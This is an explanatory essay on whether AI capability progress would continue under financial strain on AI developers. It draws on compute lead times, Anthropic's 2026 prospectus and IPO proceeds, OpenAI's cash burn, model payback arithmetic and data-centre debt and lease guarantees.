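# Will AI progress continue if AI developers run short of money? The financial, market and technical evidence

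## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train leading general-purpose AI models. Training models and running them for customers takes an enormous amount of computing, which at some developers costs far more than customers pay. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expects to spend $45 billion more in cash than it takes in during 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). The models keep improving, however. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter issue from late November, reported both a steep market drop and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven since 1859. A mathematician at Anthropic found the proof with the company's model, Claude.

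Many people think AI progress will continue whatever happens to developers' finances. Others expect it to slow badly if developers come under financial strain, meaning that they have difficulty paying for planned spending from revenue, cash in hand or new funding.

The claim that AI progress will continue if developers run short of money is nearly impossible to refute when stated this loosely, because one better model ten years from now would confirm it. Testing it requires specifying whose money runs short, by how much, and what pace of improvement counts as continuing. It also requires separating three questions that can have different answers: whether a given company survives, whether spending across the sector holds up, and whether capabilities keep improving.

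### From funding to capability

AI developers turn money into capability in several steps. They raise funds from shareholders or lenders and collect revenue from customers. They use this money to buy chips or rent them from the large cloud companies that own most AI data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Oracle. The chips supply compute, which means both the computing work and the chip capacity needed for it.

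Developers then split their compute between inference and research. Inference, which is running a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks, earns revenue. Research compute goes to experiments and training. Experiments lead to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that produce a more capable model from the same compute. Larger training runs also make models more capable. Better models attract more customers, whose payments cover some of the next round of chips and help persuade investors to pay for the rest.

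This loop takes longer as the sums grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a 2025 analysis by a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates the wait between planning a project and using its results. Renting up to $30 million of chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion of them takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A project of around $300 billion needs new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for growth in steps and to check the returns on each step before funding the next, so longer waits would slow the growth of compute even if nobody were short of money.

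The same delays soften a funding shortage, but only temporarily. Nearly finished data centres will usually still open after new funding stops. Developers can also get temporary relief by shifting compute between uses. Epoch AI thought that they could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two just by giving training a larger share of their compute.

### A small developer's accounts

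Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a year. Larkspur, an invented AI developer with one model, receives $10 million from its customers in December, so it tells investors that its run-rate revenue is $120 million. Its customers paid it $80 million over the whole year, including December.

Larkspur spends $48 million on serving its customers, nearly all of it on compute for inference. That leaves $32 million of its $80 million revenue, so its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 40%. It spends another $22 million on sales and administration and $110 million on research, which brings its operating costs to $180 million and its operating loss to $100 million. Those costs include $15 million in shares given to staff. Companies often publish an "adjusted" loss that excludes such items, and Larkspur's would be $85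 million.

In the last week of December, Larkspur buys chips for $40 million. This is capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets. The cash leaves the bank immediately, but accountants spread the cost over the years the chips will work, so hardly any of it appears in this year's operating loss. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. Share awards use no cash, so Larkspur's operations consume $85 million (ignoring tax, interest and late payers). The chips take another $40 million, which makes free cash flow minus $125 million. Negative free cash flow is called cash burn. At this rate, the $200 million Larkspur has in the bank will last about nineteen months. It could borrow, but if lenders want 10% a year when a safe government bond pays 4%, it faces a credit spread of six percentage points, a market measure of the risk that it will default.

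Suppose funding stops. Larkspur could shut down its research entirely and make an operating profit of $10 million from its existing customers, at least until they left for a rival's better model. The company would survive but would no longer contribute to progress. Alternatively, it could go bankrupt, and a richer rival could hire its researchers and take over its chips, so much of the research would continue. A developer's survival or failure is therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress will continue.

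### Three versions of the claim

Pace needs a yardstick. One is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one score per model. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with expert advisers from over 30 countries, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time of the horizon for software tasks, at 80% success, at roughly seven months over the previous six years. At that pace the horizon grows about elevenfold in two years. If the doubling time stretched to fourteen months, it would grow a little over threefold. Progress "continues" in both cases, though a business or a government planning around the difference would hardly see it that way. The weakest reading is that nothing goes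 backwards, and this is close to certain, because a trained model is a file that others can keep running after its maker closes. (Access could still become dearer or vanish for a time.)

The claim then becomes three conditional forecasts, forecasts of one thing given that another happens.

Suppose one developer fails and the others carry on. For progress to continue at the same pace, the rivals must already be near the frontier, and others must hire the failed company's staff and start using its chips fairly quickly. Above all, lenders must not respond to the failure by refusing to lend to everyone else. If they do, this case becomes one of the two below.

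If spending across the sector instead levelled off, compute would still grow for a while, because each year's purchases add to the chips already running. A toy calculation shows how much. Annual spending on chips doubles every year until it reaches 100, and every chip lasts five years. Spending then either stays at 100 or drops at once to 50.

| Years after the change | Chips in use, spending flat at 100 | Chips in use, spending cut to 50 |
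|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | 194 |
| 1 | 288 | 238 |
| 2 | 375 | 275 |
| 3 | 450 | 300 |
| 4 | 500 | 300 |
| 5 | 500 | 250 |

Before the change the stock was doubling every year. With flat spending it grows by 48% in the first year and 11% in the fourth, then stops. The figures count chips by purchase cost, and newer chips do more work per dollar, so actual compute would grow somewhat faster. *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, a 2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, puts the shelf life of AI data centres at perhaps three to five years. A three-year chip life would end the growth two years sooner in both columns. For capabilities to keep improving at their old pace under flat spending, cheaper chips and faster algorithmic progress would have to make up the whole shortfall, and a slower pace seems more likely.

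The claim is least likely to hold if spending falls sharply. Even then, the stock of chips in the example grows for three years before it shrinks. Progress could continue at the old pace if investors soon reversed the fall. If the fall lasted, progress could keep that pace only if nearly all of it came from better methods, which researchers would have to find with less compute for experiments than they had expected.

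### Lost money and bad news

A financial shock can slow AI progress by leaving developers with less money. It can also be evidence that progress is already slowing, if investors sell because they have learned something discouraging about the technology. One way to tell these apart is to imagine a government or a rich company replacing every lost dollar. Progress would return to its old pace if lack of money had caused the slowdown, but the new money would produce little progress if the methods had stopped yielding improvements.

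Estimating how a loss of funding affects AI progress requires cases where funding fell for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, such as a rise in interest rates, along with records of chip orders, research budgets and model quality over the following two or three years. Using a financial shock as evidence about AI's abilities requires knowing why investors sold and whether they had information that tests of the models had not already provided. A fall in share prices adds little where good capability measurements exist.

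Investors can also get news that is bad for shareholders but unrelated to AI capability, such as competition holding prices down or data-centre builders having borrowed too much. TechStory reported a similar distinction from the economist Jason Furman, who could not rule out a bubble in the technology but was much more worried about valuations. From the accounts available, the falls of November 2026 seem to have reflected mostly bad news about spending. Cahn (2026), in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, blamed unsustainable capital expenditure and wrote that AI capabilities were meanwhile "jumping upwards". As an investor in young companies who says he sees data at least six months before the wider market, he is well informed but also has a stake in the answer. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, also attributed the downturn to worries about spending, as well as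 to the prospect of tighter regulation after the midterm elections.

Some sceptics would instead see a crash as investors belatedly recognising that scaling does not work. In his late-2025 essay *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, Storm called the data-centre boom a bubble that would be costly to society when it burst, and doubted that scaling would deliver the intelligence it was supposed to. The mathematical results of 2026 have since made his technical doubts harder to sustain.

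### Who holds which position

The economist Tyler Cowen gives the plainest statement that AI progress would survive a crash. Asked in 2026 what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much." He thinks one or more big AI companies might go bankrupt, but points out that Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. Christopher Tucci of Imperial College Business School made the same comparison in comments to Fast Company. The investor Ruchir Sharma expects rising bond yields to end the boom. According to Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫?* (2026), a Chinese summary of his *Foreign Affairs* article, he also predicts a shake-out among some 70,000 AI start-ups, after which a few survivors will push the technology on. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) lists Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI among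 those who acknowledge a bubble but remain optimistic about AI's advance. In *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown* (2026), the journalist Reed Albergotti goes further and doubts that money will be what derails AI.

Most of this is a claim that progress would not end. Cowen allows that its exact speed will vary with economic circumstances. Mowshowitz is more specific about speed in *Bubble Bubble Toil and Trouble* (October 2025). He expected a fall in prices to slow progress only slightly in most cases, but made an exception for a fall that reflected lower expectations of what AI would be able to do.

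The opposing argument is that AI progress depends on investment that keeps multiplying. A reader put this to Benjamin Todd, who had written about a possible crash in AI stocks. The reader argued that exponential growth in compute and in algorithmic progress drives AI forward, and that both depend on exponential growth in money and in people entering the field. A burst bubble would therefore break the growth in money, and probably in people too. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot. But he replied that stocks can crash without investment falling much, and that past spending has already "baked in" so much compute growth that a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, by which time new advances might have revived investment. The reader then thought a downward spiral less likely. Todd also conceded that his point about stocks crashing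 without a large fall in investment had weakened since he first wrote, because debt now pays for much more of the building.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same mechanism as an economic bottleneck. In February 2026 they estimated that the computing for a leading training run cost about $500 million, and they expected the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Returns on this investment were uncertain because many businesses were struggling to put AI to use. If the revenue doesn't materialize, they write, companies may sharply reduce their spending on scale. Training compute, which had been growing fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would depend more on algorithmic progress.

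They cite studies in which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, with anything from twofold to sixfold possible. Combined with their figure of fivefold yearly growth in compute, that gives a yearly gain of roughly fifteenfold. If compute stopped growing, the gain would fall to threefold, provided that researchers could keep finding better methods at the old rate. Epoch AI doubts they could, since less compute means fewer or smaller experiments. Much of the disagreement between Cowen's side and this one is about whether that rate would hold and how soon investment would recover.

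The *International AI Safety Report* also includes four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries: AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A significant drop in AI investment is one possible cause of the stall, and investors' disappointment with returns contributes to the slowdown. The OECD judged all four scenarios plausible. In the stall scenario, capabilities level off after 2025. This year's results have already passed that level, so a stall that began now would start from a higher one.

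A narrower view is that the trouble is limited to particular companies. Dina puts OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion and Anthropic's at $567 million. Landymore reports that OpenAI was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round shortly after Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. He also cites an investor in both companies who considered OpenAI the biggest loser from Anthropic's sale. On this view, capital is moving between developers more than it is leaving them. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) applies a similar idea to countries, arguing that a bust in the United States could benefit China in the long term.

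In *OpenAI's doom loop*, Blakeley (2026) argues that the damage would spread because so many other companies have tied themselves to OpenAI. A year earlier, Transformer had warned that the debts between AI companies could lead to cascading failure. Its example was Oracle, which was reportedly preparing to borrow another $100 billion over four years to supply OpenAI with computing. If OpenAI could not pay, the outcome for everyone else would depend on whether Oracle and similar suppliers could find other customers for the same chips.

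## What developers' accounts show: revenue, margins and cash

OpenAI's ability to pay suppliers such as Oracle depends on its revenue, costs and cash. As a private company, it does not have to publish these figures. Anthropic had to publish its own in October 2026, because a company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before it can sell shares to the American public. These two are the best-documented AI developers, though the evidence on Anthropic is much better.

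### How far to trust each kind of figure

Audited accounts in a public filing deserve the most trust, since an outside accountant has checked them and investors can sue if they are false. But a prospectus also contains less reliable material. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgment on its accuracy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, points out that the interim statements are unaudited, so the figures for this year are Anthropic's own claims, although it is legally liable for them.

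Leaked audited statements are somewhat weaker evidence. An accountant has checked these too, but outsiders may see only part of them, without the notes that explain how the company calculated the figures. OpenAI's 2025 results are in this group.

Figures that a company gives to prospective investors are weaker evidence still, because nobody outside the company has checked them and the company chooses which ones to give. Anthropic's filing can be used to test such figures. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported the company's second-quarter forecasts, made during that quarter. Fortune (2026) reported the preliminary second-quarter result in August, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives preliminary third-quarter figures.

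| Anthropic in 2026 | Told to investors | Later filed |
|---|---|---|
| Second-quarter revenue, forecast | $10.9 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Second-quarter operating profit, forecast | $559 million | $974 million |
| Second-quarter revenue, preliminary | over $11.5 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Third-quarter revenue, preliminary | $16.8 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Third-quarter adjusted operating margin, preliminary | 11% | 15% |

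The revenue figures were close to the final results, and the preliminary ones were within about 1%. The profit forecast was much less accurate. Profit here is a small difference between large revenue and large costs, so revenue 6% above forecast put profit 74% above forecast, even though costs were also slightly higher than planned. All the errors made the final result look better than the forecast. That may be luck, but a company about to sell shares also has a reason to set forecasts it can beat.

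Forecasts for later years have been less accurate. Less than a year before its first profitable quarter, Anthropic was telling investors that it did not expect a profitable full year before 2028, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. OpenAI, by contrast, has been too optimistic. It now expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, which implies an original forecast of around $25 billion.

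Run-rate revenue is the least reliable of the four. Anthropic's rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, according to the research firm Sacra. The October figure implies revenue of about $6.7 billion a month. If Anthropic earns that much in each month of the last quarter, its 2026 revenue will be about $53 billion, a third less than the run-rate. The run-rates are consistent with Anthropic's filing, since a straight line from July's monthly rate to October's gives third-quarter revenue of $17.5 billion, quite close to what the company reported. But a run-rate assumes that current revenue will continue for a year, and customers who pay by usage can cut back at any time.

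Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns that comparing run-rates between developers is even less reliable. (Augment has a position in Anthropic.) One company may annualize its latest month's revenue and another its latest quarter's. When a customer buys through a cloud company that keeps part of the price, one developer may count the full price and another only what it receives. Accounting rules don't define a run-rate, so a company can revise its figure without changing its accounts. OpenAI restated its annualized revenue in October 2026.

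### Anthropic's operating results and its $104 billion loss

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (Parekh, 2026). It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The amended prospectus of 2 November added figures for the third quarter.

| $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
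|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Operating income | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Adjusted operating income (approximate) | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The first-quarter operating figures come from subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals. The adjusted figures for the other two quarters come from the published margins of 19% and 15%.

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months was $104 billion, about three times its revenue, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Of this loss, $94 billion was an accounting charge, most of it connected with convertible notes.

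A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose that Larkspur, the invented developer, is worth $200 million and borrows $10 million on a note that converts into a twentieth of its shares. If investors later value Larkspur at $2 billion, the lender's twentieth is worth $100 million, so Larkspur must record a debt of $100 million and a loss of $90 million. Larkspur has paid out no cash, so the loss doesn't affect whether it can buy chips. Its other shareholders do bear a cost, because they have promised away a share of the company that turned out to be valuable.

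The same thing happened to Anthropic on a much larger scale. Parekh attributes $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion first-half loss to revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, and another $8.8 billion to revaluing agreements to sell such notes. Without those two charges, Anthropic would have made a profit of around half a billion dollars. Mowshowitz adds that the notes had in effect already become shares. The size of the net loss is therefore useless as a measure of financial strain. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the loss grew as investors valued the company more highly.

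Operating income leaves these charges out. On this measure, Anthropic made its first profit in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. According to the prospectus, as Rijo quotes it, one of the two main reasons for the loss was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

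The other was $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments, which costs far more than compute under multi-year contracts. This is almost as much as Anthropic had spent on all its compute in the previous quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company expects to replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure opens. If that works, the loss was a temporary result of growing faster than its contracts allowed for. If demand keeps exceeding what Anthropic has reserved, the expensive rentals could continue for a while and hurt its margins, but this would hardly be a sign of weak demand.

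The adjusted figures exclude both share awards and non-cash donations. Donation matching accounts for $2.0 billion of the gap between the adjusted and unadjusted results for the third quarter, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so is presumably mostly share awards. Adjusted income rose slightly in dollars but fell as a share of revenue. I think anyone valuing the shares would naturally object that the slower revenue growth matters more, since growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

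Price cuts explain part of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so higher usage and other gains must have added about $6.0 billion.

Revenue per dollar spent on compute is the best single measure of Anthropic's improvement. Parekh's figures imply 40 cents in the first quarter of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts it at just under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when compute cost $5.6 billion. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew almost fifteenfold while the cost of compute grew fourfold.

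This ratio appears to count compute for research as well as for serving customers, which makes it a stricter measure than gross margin. It also depends on what Anthropic pays for its chips. Analytics Drift suggests that a reduced rate for compute in May and June helped the second-quarter profit, and the third quarter's expensive rentals will have lowered the ratio. One quarter at $2.08 is therefore weak evidence of where the ratio will settle, but neither effect is large enough to explain a threefold rise in six months.

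### Anthropic's cash and the sum its share sale raised

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Tully found that capital expenditure took only $482 million of this, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Sacra puts operating cash flow for the first nine months at $6.6 billion, so the third quarter contributed around $2.7 billion despite the operating loss.

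Cash flow for the half-year was well above even the adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion. Interest on the company's savings probably explains some of the difference, and the timing of payments more of it, for instance if customers paid in advance or suppliers had not yet billed the company. Such timing gains shrink when growth slows.

Anthropic's capital expenditure is also about to rise. It has mostly rented computing power from companies that bought the chips, but according to Tully it now plans to buy the chips for some dedicated data centres. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. As with Larkspur's chips, Anthropic would pay first and record the expense later, so it could report rising operating profits and negative free cash flow in the same quarter.

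Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while Parekh gives $131.7 billion at the end of June and Mowshowitz $131 billion. The higher figure seems more likely to be right, because two independent readers of the prospectus agree on it. Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding, so on the higher figure it had used up less than $10 billion of its investors' money on balance. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found only two non-bank companies with larger cash reserves, Google and Berkshire Hathaway. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion available by the end of September, but this figure includes an unused credit line.

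The initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, then added between $81 billion and $119.5 billion, according to news reports. The reported figures are all correct but vary because they include different things.

| Stage | Shares | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plan on 17 November | 825 million at $70–78 | $58–64 billion |
| Price set on 18 November | 980 million at $83 | $81.3 billion |
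| Closing on 20 November, with the banks' option | 1,127 million at $83 | $93.5 billion |
| Closing, with the private sale as well | 1,440 million at $83 | $119.5 billion |

The plan comes from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced a larger sale at a higher price. Multiplying the new number of shares by the new price gives the figure in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), which rounds to the $81 billion that Landymore reported. At the closing, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the banks running the sale had also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares.

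Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees from its public offering and a private share sale. The public offering brought in $91.6 billion, excluding about $2 billion that went to existing shareholders who sold some of the shares. The private sale, at the same price per share, brought in $26.0 billion from seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom.

More than a fifth of that came from companies that sell chips or computing, and Anthropic will pay some of it back to them as a customer. These investors know the industry well, but they also gain from the spending their investment makes possible. Their money is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in Anthropic's profits than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

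Together with the September figure, the proceeds give Anthropic access to roughly $260 billion. The Associated Press reports that $70 billion of its spending commitments fall due within twelve months, so the company is very unlikely to run out of money in the next year. But its commitments total $895.4 billion, and Williams calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover them.

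### OpenAI's losses and its need for new money

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors. Its operating loss was $20.92 billion. It had $2.60 of costs for each dollar of revenue, compared with $1.03 for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's net loss was $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the gap of about $40 billion between the two losses to revaluing convertible instruments and preferred shares, so the gap, like Anthropic's equivalent charge, is a poor guide to whether the company can pay its bills.

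Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing and also owns part of it. This could make OpenAI's position a bit safer than it looks from the loss alone. Microsoft has a reason to accept late payment or a lower price if OpenAI would otherwise go bankrupt, because bankruptcy would destroy its investment. It might equally refuse because it already has too much at stake.

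OpenAI's losses have kept growing in 2026. Augment, citing The Information, gives first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of minus 122%, which works out at a loss of around $7 billion. The margin improved from minus 160% in 2025, but the dollar loss has since risen steeply, to either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion in the latest reported quarter.

Both figures cover the same three months. The $13.5 billion figure counts share awards to staff as a cost and the $10.9 billion figure leaves them out, so the awards were worth about $2.6 billion. The larger figure is more useful to an investor, because staff would presumably want more cash if they did not get shares, and every new share leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The smaller figure is a better starting point for estimating when OpenAI will run out of money, since share awards use no cash.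 It also happens to be close to a quarter of the $45 billion in cash that OpenAI expects to burn this year.

OpenAI's share awards to staff currently use no cash, but that could change under financial strain. Staff find the awards attractive only while they expect the shares to hold their value. If OpenAI's valuation fell a long way, it might have to replace some of the awards with cash salaries.

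OpenAI's cash burn this year is about $20 billion above its forecast, as much as the funding round that Landymore reported the company was struggling to close. At a burn rate of $45 billion a year, the round would cover a little over five months.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has lowered the valuation it is seeking to $1.25 trillion. Existing owners could easily bear the extra dilution, since $20 billion buys about 1.6% of the company at that valuation and only 3.2% at half of it. Difficulty in closing the round is more worrying if it means that investors won't provide the money at any price OpenAI would accept. But it might mean only that the two sides are still negotiating, or that Anthropic's share sale had just absorbed much of the available money.

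OpenAI depends on new funding in a way that Anthropic currently does not. How soon OpenAI would run short of money without that funding depends on how much cash it holds and how much planned spending it can postpone.

### Does each model pay for itself?

A common defence of losses like OpenAI's is that each model earns back what it cost to develop, and the company loses money only because it is already paying for a bigger one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrated this argument with simple numbers in a 2025 interview with John Collison. In his example, a company spends $100 million on training a model in 2023 and earns $200 million from it in 2024. During 2024 it also spends $1 billion on the next model, which earns $2 billion in 2025, when the company spends $10 billion on the one after that. Its accounts show a loss of $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, although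 each of the first two models earned twice what it cost to train.

A little algebra makes the argument easier to test. Let *R* be the research cost of the current model, *k* the multiple of that cost which the model earns back after the expense of running it, and *g* the cost of the next model as a multiple of the current one. While the company sells one model and develops the next, its result is

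(*k* − *g*) × *R*.

In Amodei's example, *k* is 2 and *g* is 10. The company reports a loss whenever *g* is greater than *k*, but the models are worth building as long as *k* is greater than 1.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (January 2026, revised in March) estimates the equivalent of *k* for GPT-5. While GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model, from August to December 2025, the company earned about $6 billion in revenue and spent about $4 billion on inference, which left $2 billion. Research in the months before the launch had cost about $5 billion, so GPT-5 earned back two-fifths of its research cost, a *k* of 0.4. Including marketing and administration would increase the shortfall.

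This result depends on which revenue and research costs the calculation assigns to GPT-5. It counts all of OpenAI's revenue while GPT-5 was the main model, including revenue from older models and from subscribers who would have stayed anyway, so it overstates the revenue GPT-5 brought in. It also overstates GPT-5's costs, because it includes all the research from the months before launch, and some of that research will have helped later models. If only two-fifths of that research was for GPT-5, the model broke even.

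OpenAI also replaced the model after four months, too soon to earn back the $5 billion. The model brought in about $500 million a month after inference costs, so it would have needed ten months. To break even in four months on the same revenue, OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of 83%, compared with the 33% that these figures imply.

So the claim that each model pays for itself fails for GPT-5 on Epoch AI's assumptions, though assigning research costs differently could change that result. Losses can still be rational in a fast-growing market if customers won today pay more later and the research keeps its value, and many successful companies lost money while they grew. But growth alone does not help if *k* stays at 0.4, because a company that triples its revenue, inference costs and research budget also triples its loss. Growth can make the losses worthwhile only if *k* rises, and that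 requires better margins, models that stay competitive for longer, or research spending that grows more slowly than revenue.

Anthropic's accounts provide the best evidence that this can happen. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue covered all its operating costs, including research on models it had not yet released, because revenue had grown much faster than compute costs. In the terms used above, *k* was greater than *g*, which is a tougher condition than the one in Amodei's defence. This does not prove that every developer can do the same, since Anthropic managed it for only one quarter without adjustments, and possibly with the help of cheap compute. But it does show that a leading AI developer can keep doing research without losing money on its operations.

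### How a smaller budget would affect research

Even perfect accounts would not show how a developer will divide its compute between research and serving customers if money runs short. Managers can shift chips between the two, so last year's split shows only what they chose when money was plentiful.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and $2 billion on inference. Most of the research compute went to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of the models OpenAI released.

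If a developer had to cut its total compute by 30% without reducing the compute that serves paying customers, its research compute would fall by 42% under OpenAI's 2024 split, and by 90% if research made up only a third of the total. The percentage cut to research equals the percentage cut to total compute divided by research's share. So as inference takes up more of a developer's compute, the same overall cut removes a larger percentage of its research compute. But growth in inference also makes a cut less likely, provided that customers pay more than it costs to serve them.

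A developer could also protect research by limiting customers' usage or raising prices. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to use AI to develop better AI faster, with a warning that the business will lose to its rivals if this fails. Managers who believe that would be reluctant to cut research even if money were very short. Lenders who wanted their money back might press them to cut it, because that would be the quickest way to turn a loss into a profit.

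## Data-centre spending, debt and long-term commitments

Cutting research saves a developer money only if it can also stop paying for the chips. Many contracts oblige the developer to pay for years whether or not it uses the computing capacity, and the supplier has often borrowed to provide that capacity. The effect of a money shortage on the supply of compute therefore depends largely on which companies have committed to pay which others.

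### Where the money comes from

The large cloud companies pay for most data-centre construction. Four of them plan a combined capital expenditure of more than $740 billion in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026).

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Latest free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | −$42.4 billion (12 months to September) |
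| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | −$9.1 billion (third quarter) |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion (the remainder) | +$18.6 billion (third quarter) |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | −$2.1 billion (third quarter) |

The rating agency S&P Global adds Oracle and SpaceX, and expects the six companies to spend $1.3 trillion in 2027. That is nearly three times their 2025 total, according to *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (徐, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The 2025 total must therefore have been around $450 billion. The bond investor PIMCO gives a much lower consensus forecast for 2027, $870 billion for the five largest cloud providers. Leaving out SpaceX explains part of the gap, but PIMCO's numbers also look out of date. Its figure for the five companies' spending this year is about $690 billion, which is less than four of them now plan to spend.

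Until recently these companies could easily pay for their data centres from what their businesses earned. PIMCO estimates that capital expenditure will take 94% of their operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, up from 40% in 2023. At 94%, a fall in cash flow of more than 6% would force a company to use savings, borrow, sell shares or build less.

Most of the four companies are already raising money. Together with Oracle, the four have borrowed $326 billion this year, three times last year's total. Amazon launched a bond sale of up to $25 billion in July and is now arranging up to $80 billion of financing secured on the hardware it buys. Meta plans to sell $97.5 billion of stock. According to 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, Oracle reported free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion in its fourth-quarter results and intends to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders.

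Smaller companies have less to fall back on. Specialist cloud providers, or "neoclouds", borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. One of them, CoreWeave, had free cash flow of minus $5.7 billion in the second quarter. *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)* (Zitron, 2026) points out that some neoclouds rent their buildings from companies that borrowed to build them, such as Core Scientific and Applied Digital, so one customer's payments have to cover two sets of loans. A fund manager at Wellington told Yicai that AI infrastructure accounts for 20% of this year's high-yield bonds, which riskier borrowers issue, up from 5% in 2025.

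### One chip lease, and who loses if the tenant stops paying

Anthropic leases some of its chips from a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own them. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arrange the vehicle, which borrows from investors to buy AI chips designed by Google. Anthropic's rent repays the loans. Augment describes a deal of about $36 billion with three layers of debt. Senior lenders are repaid first and earn the least interest, while junior lenders take the first losses.

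Broadcom, which supplies the chips, also promises to cover the shortfall if the chips turn out to be worth too little to repay the senior lenders. The senior debt therefore has Broadcom's credit rating rather than Anthropic's, and lenders accept a lower interest rate. The news site Forkast puts Anthropic's debt of this kind at $71 billion. The debt does not appear on Anthropic's balance sheet, though Anthropic still has to pay the rent.

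Suppose a much smaller vehicle owes $50 million to senior lenders and $20 million to junior lenders when its tenant stops paying. It sells the chips for $40 million. The senior lenders get all of that plus $10 million from the guarantor, and the junior lenders lose everything. If the chips sold for $65 million, the guarantor would pay nothing and the junior lenders would lose only $5 million. Either way, the chips go to a new owner who presumably intends to use them. Lenders and guarantors bear the losses, which affect AI progress mainly by making them unwilling to finance such vehicles again.

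Nvidia has taken on a similar risk at a former uranium-enrichment site in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is paying for an eight-gigawatt data centre there, which OpenAI will rent. Nvidia supplies the chips and guarantees a lease that 徐 values at $100 billion or more. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could owe a large sum just as one of its biggest customers stopped buying. Such guarantees are weakest when lenders most need them, because the guarantor's income depends on the same boom.

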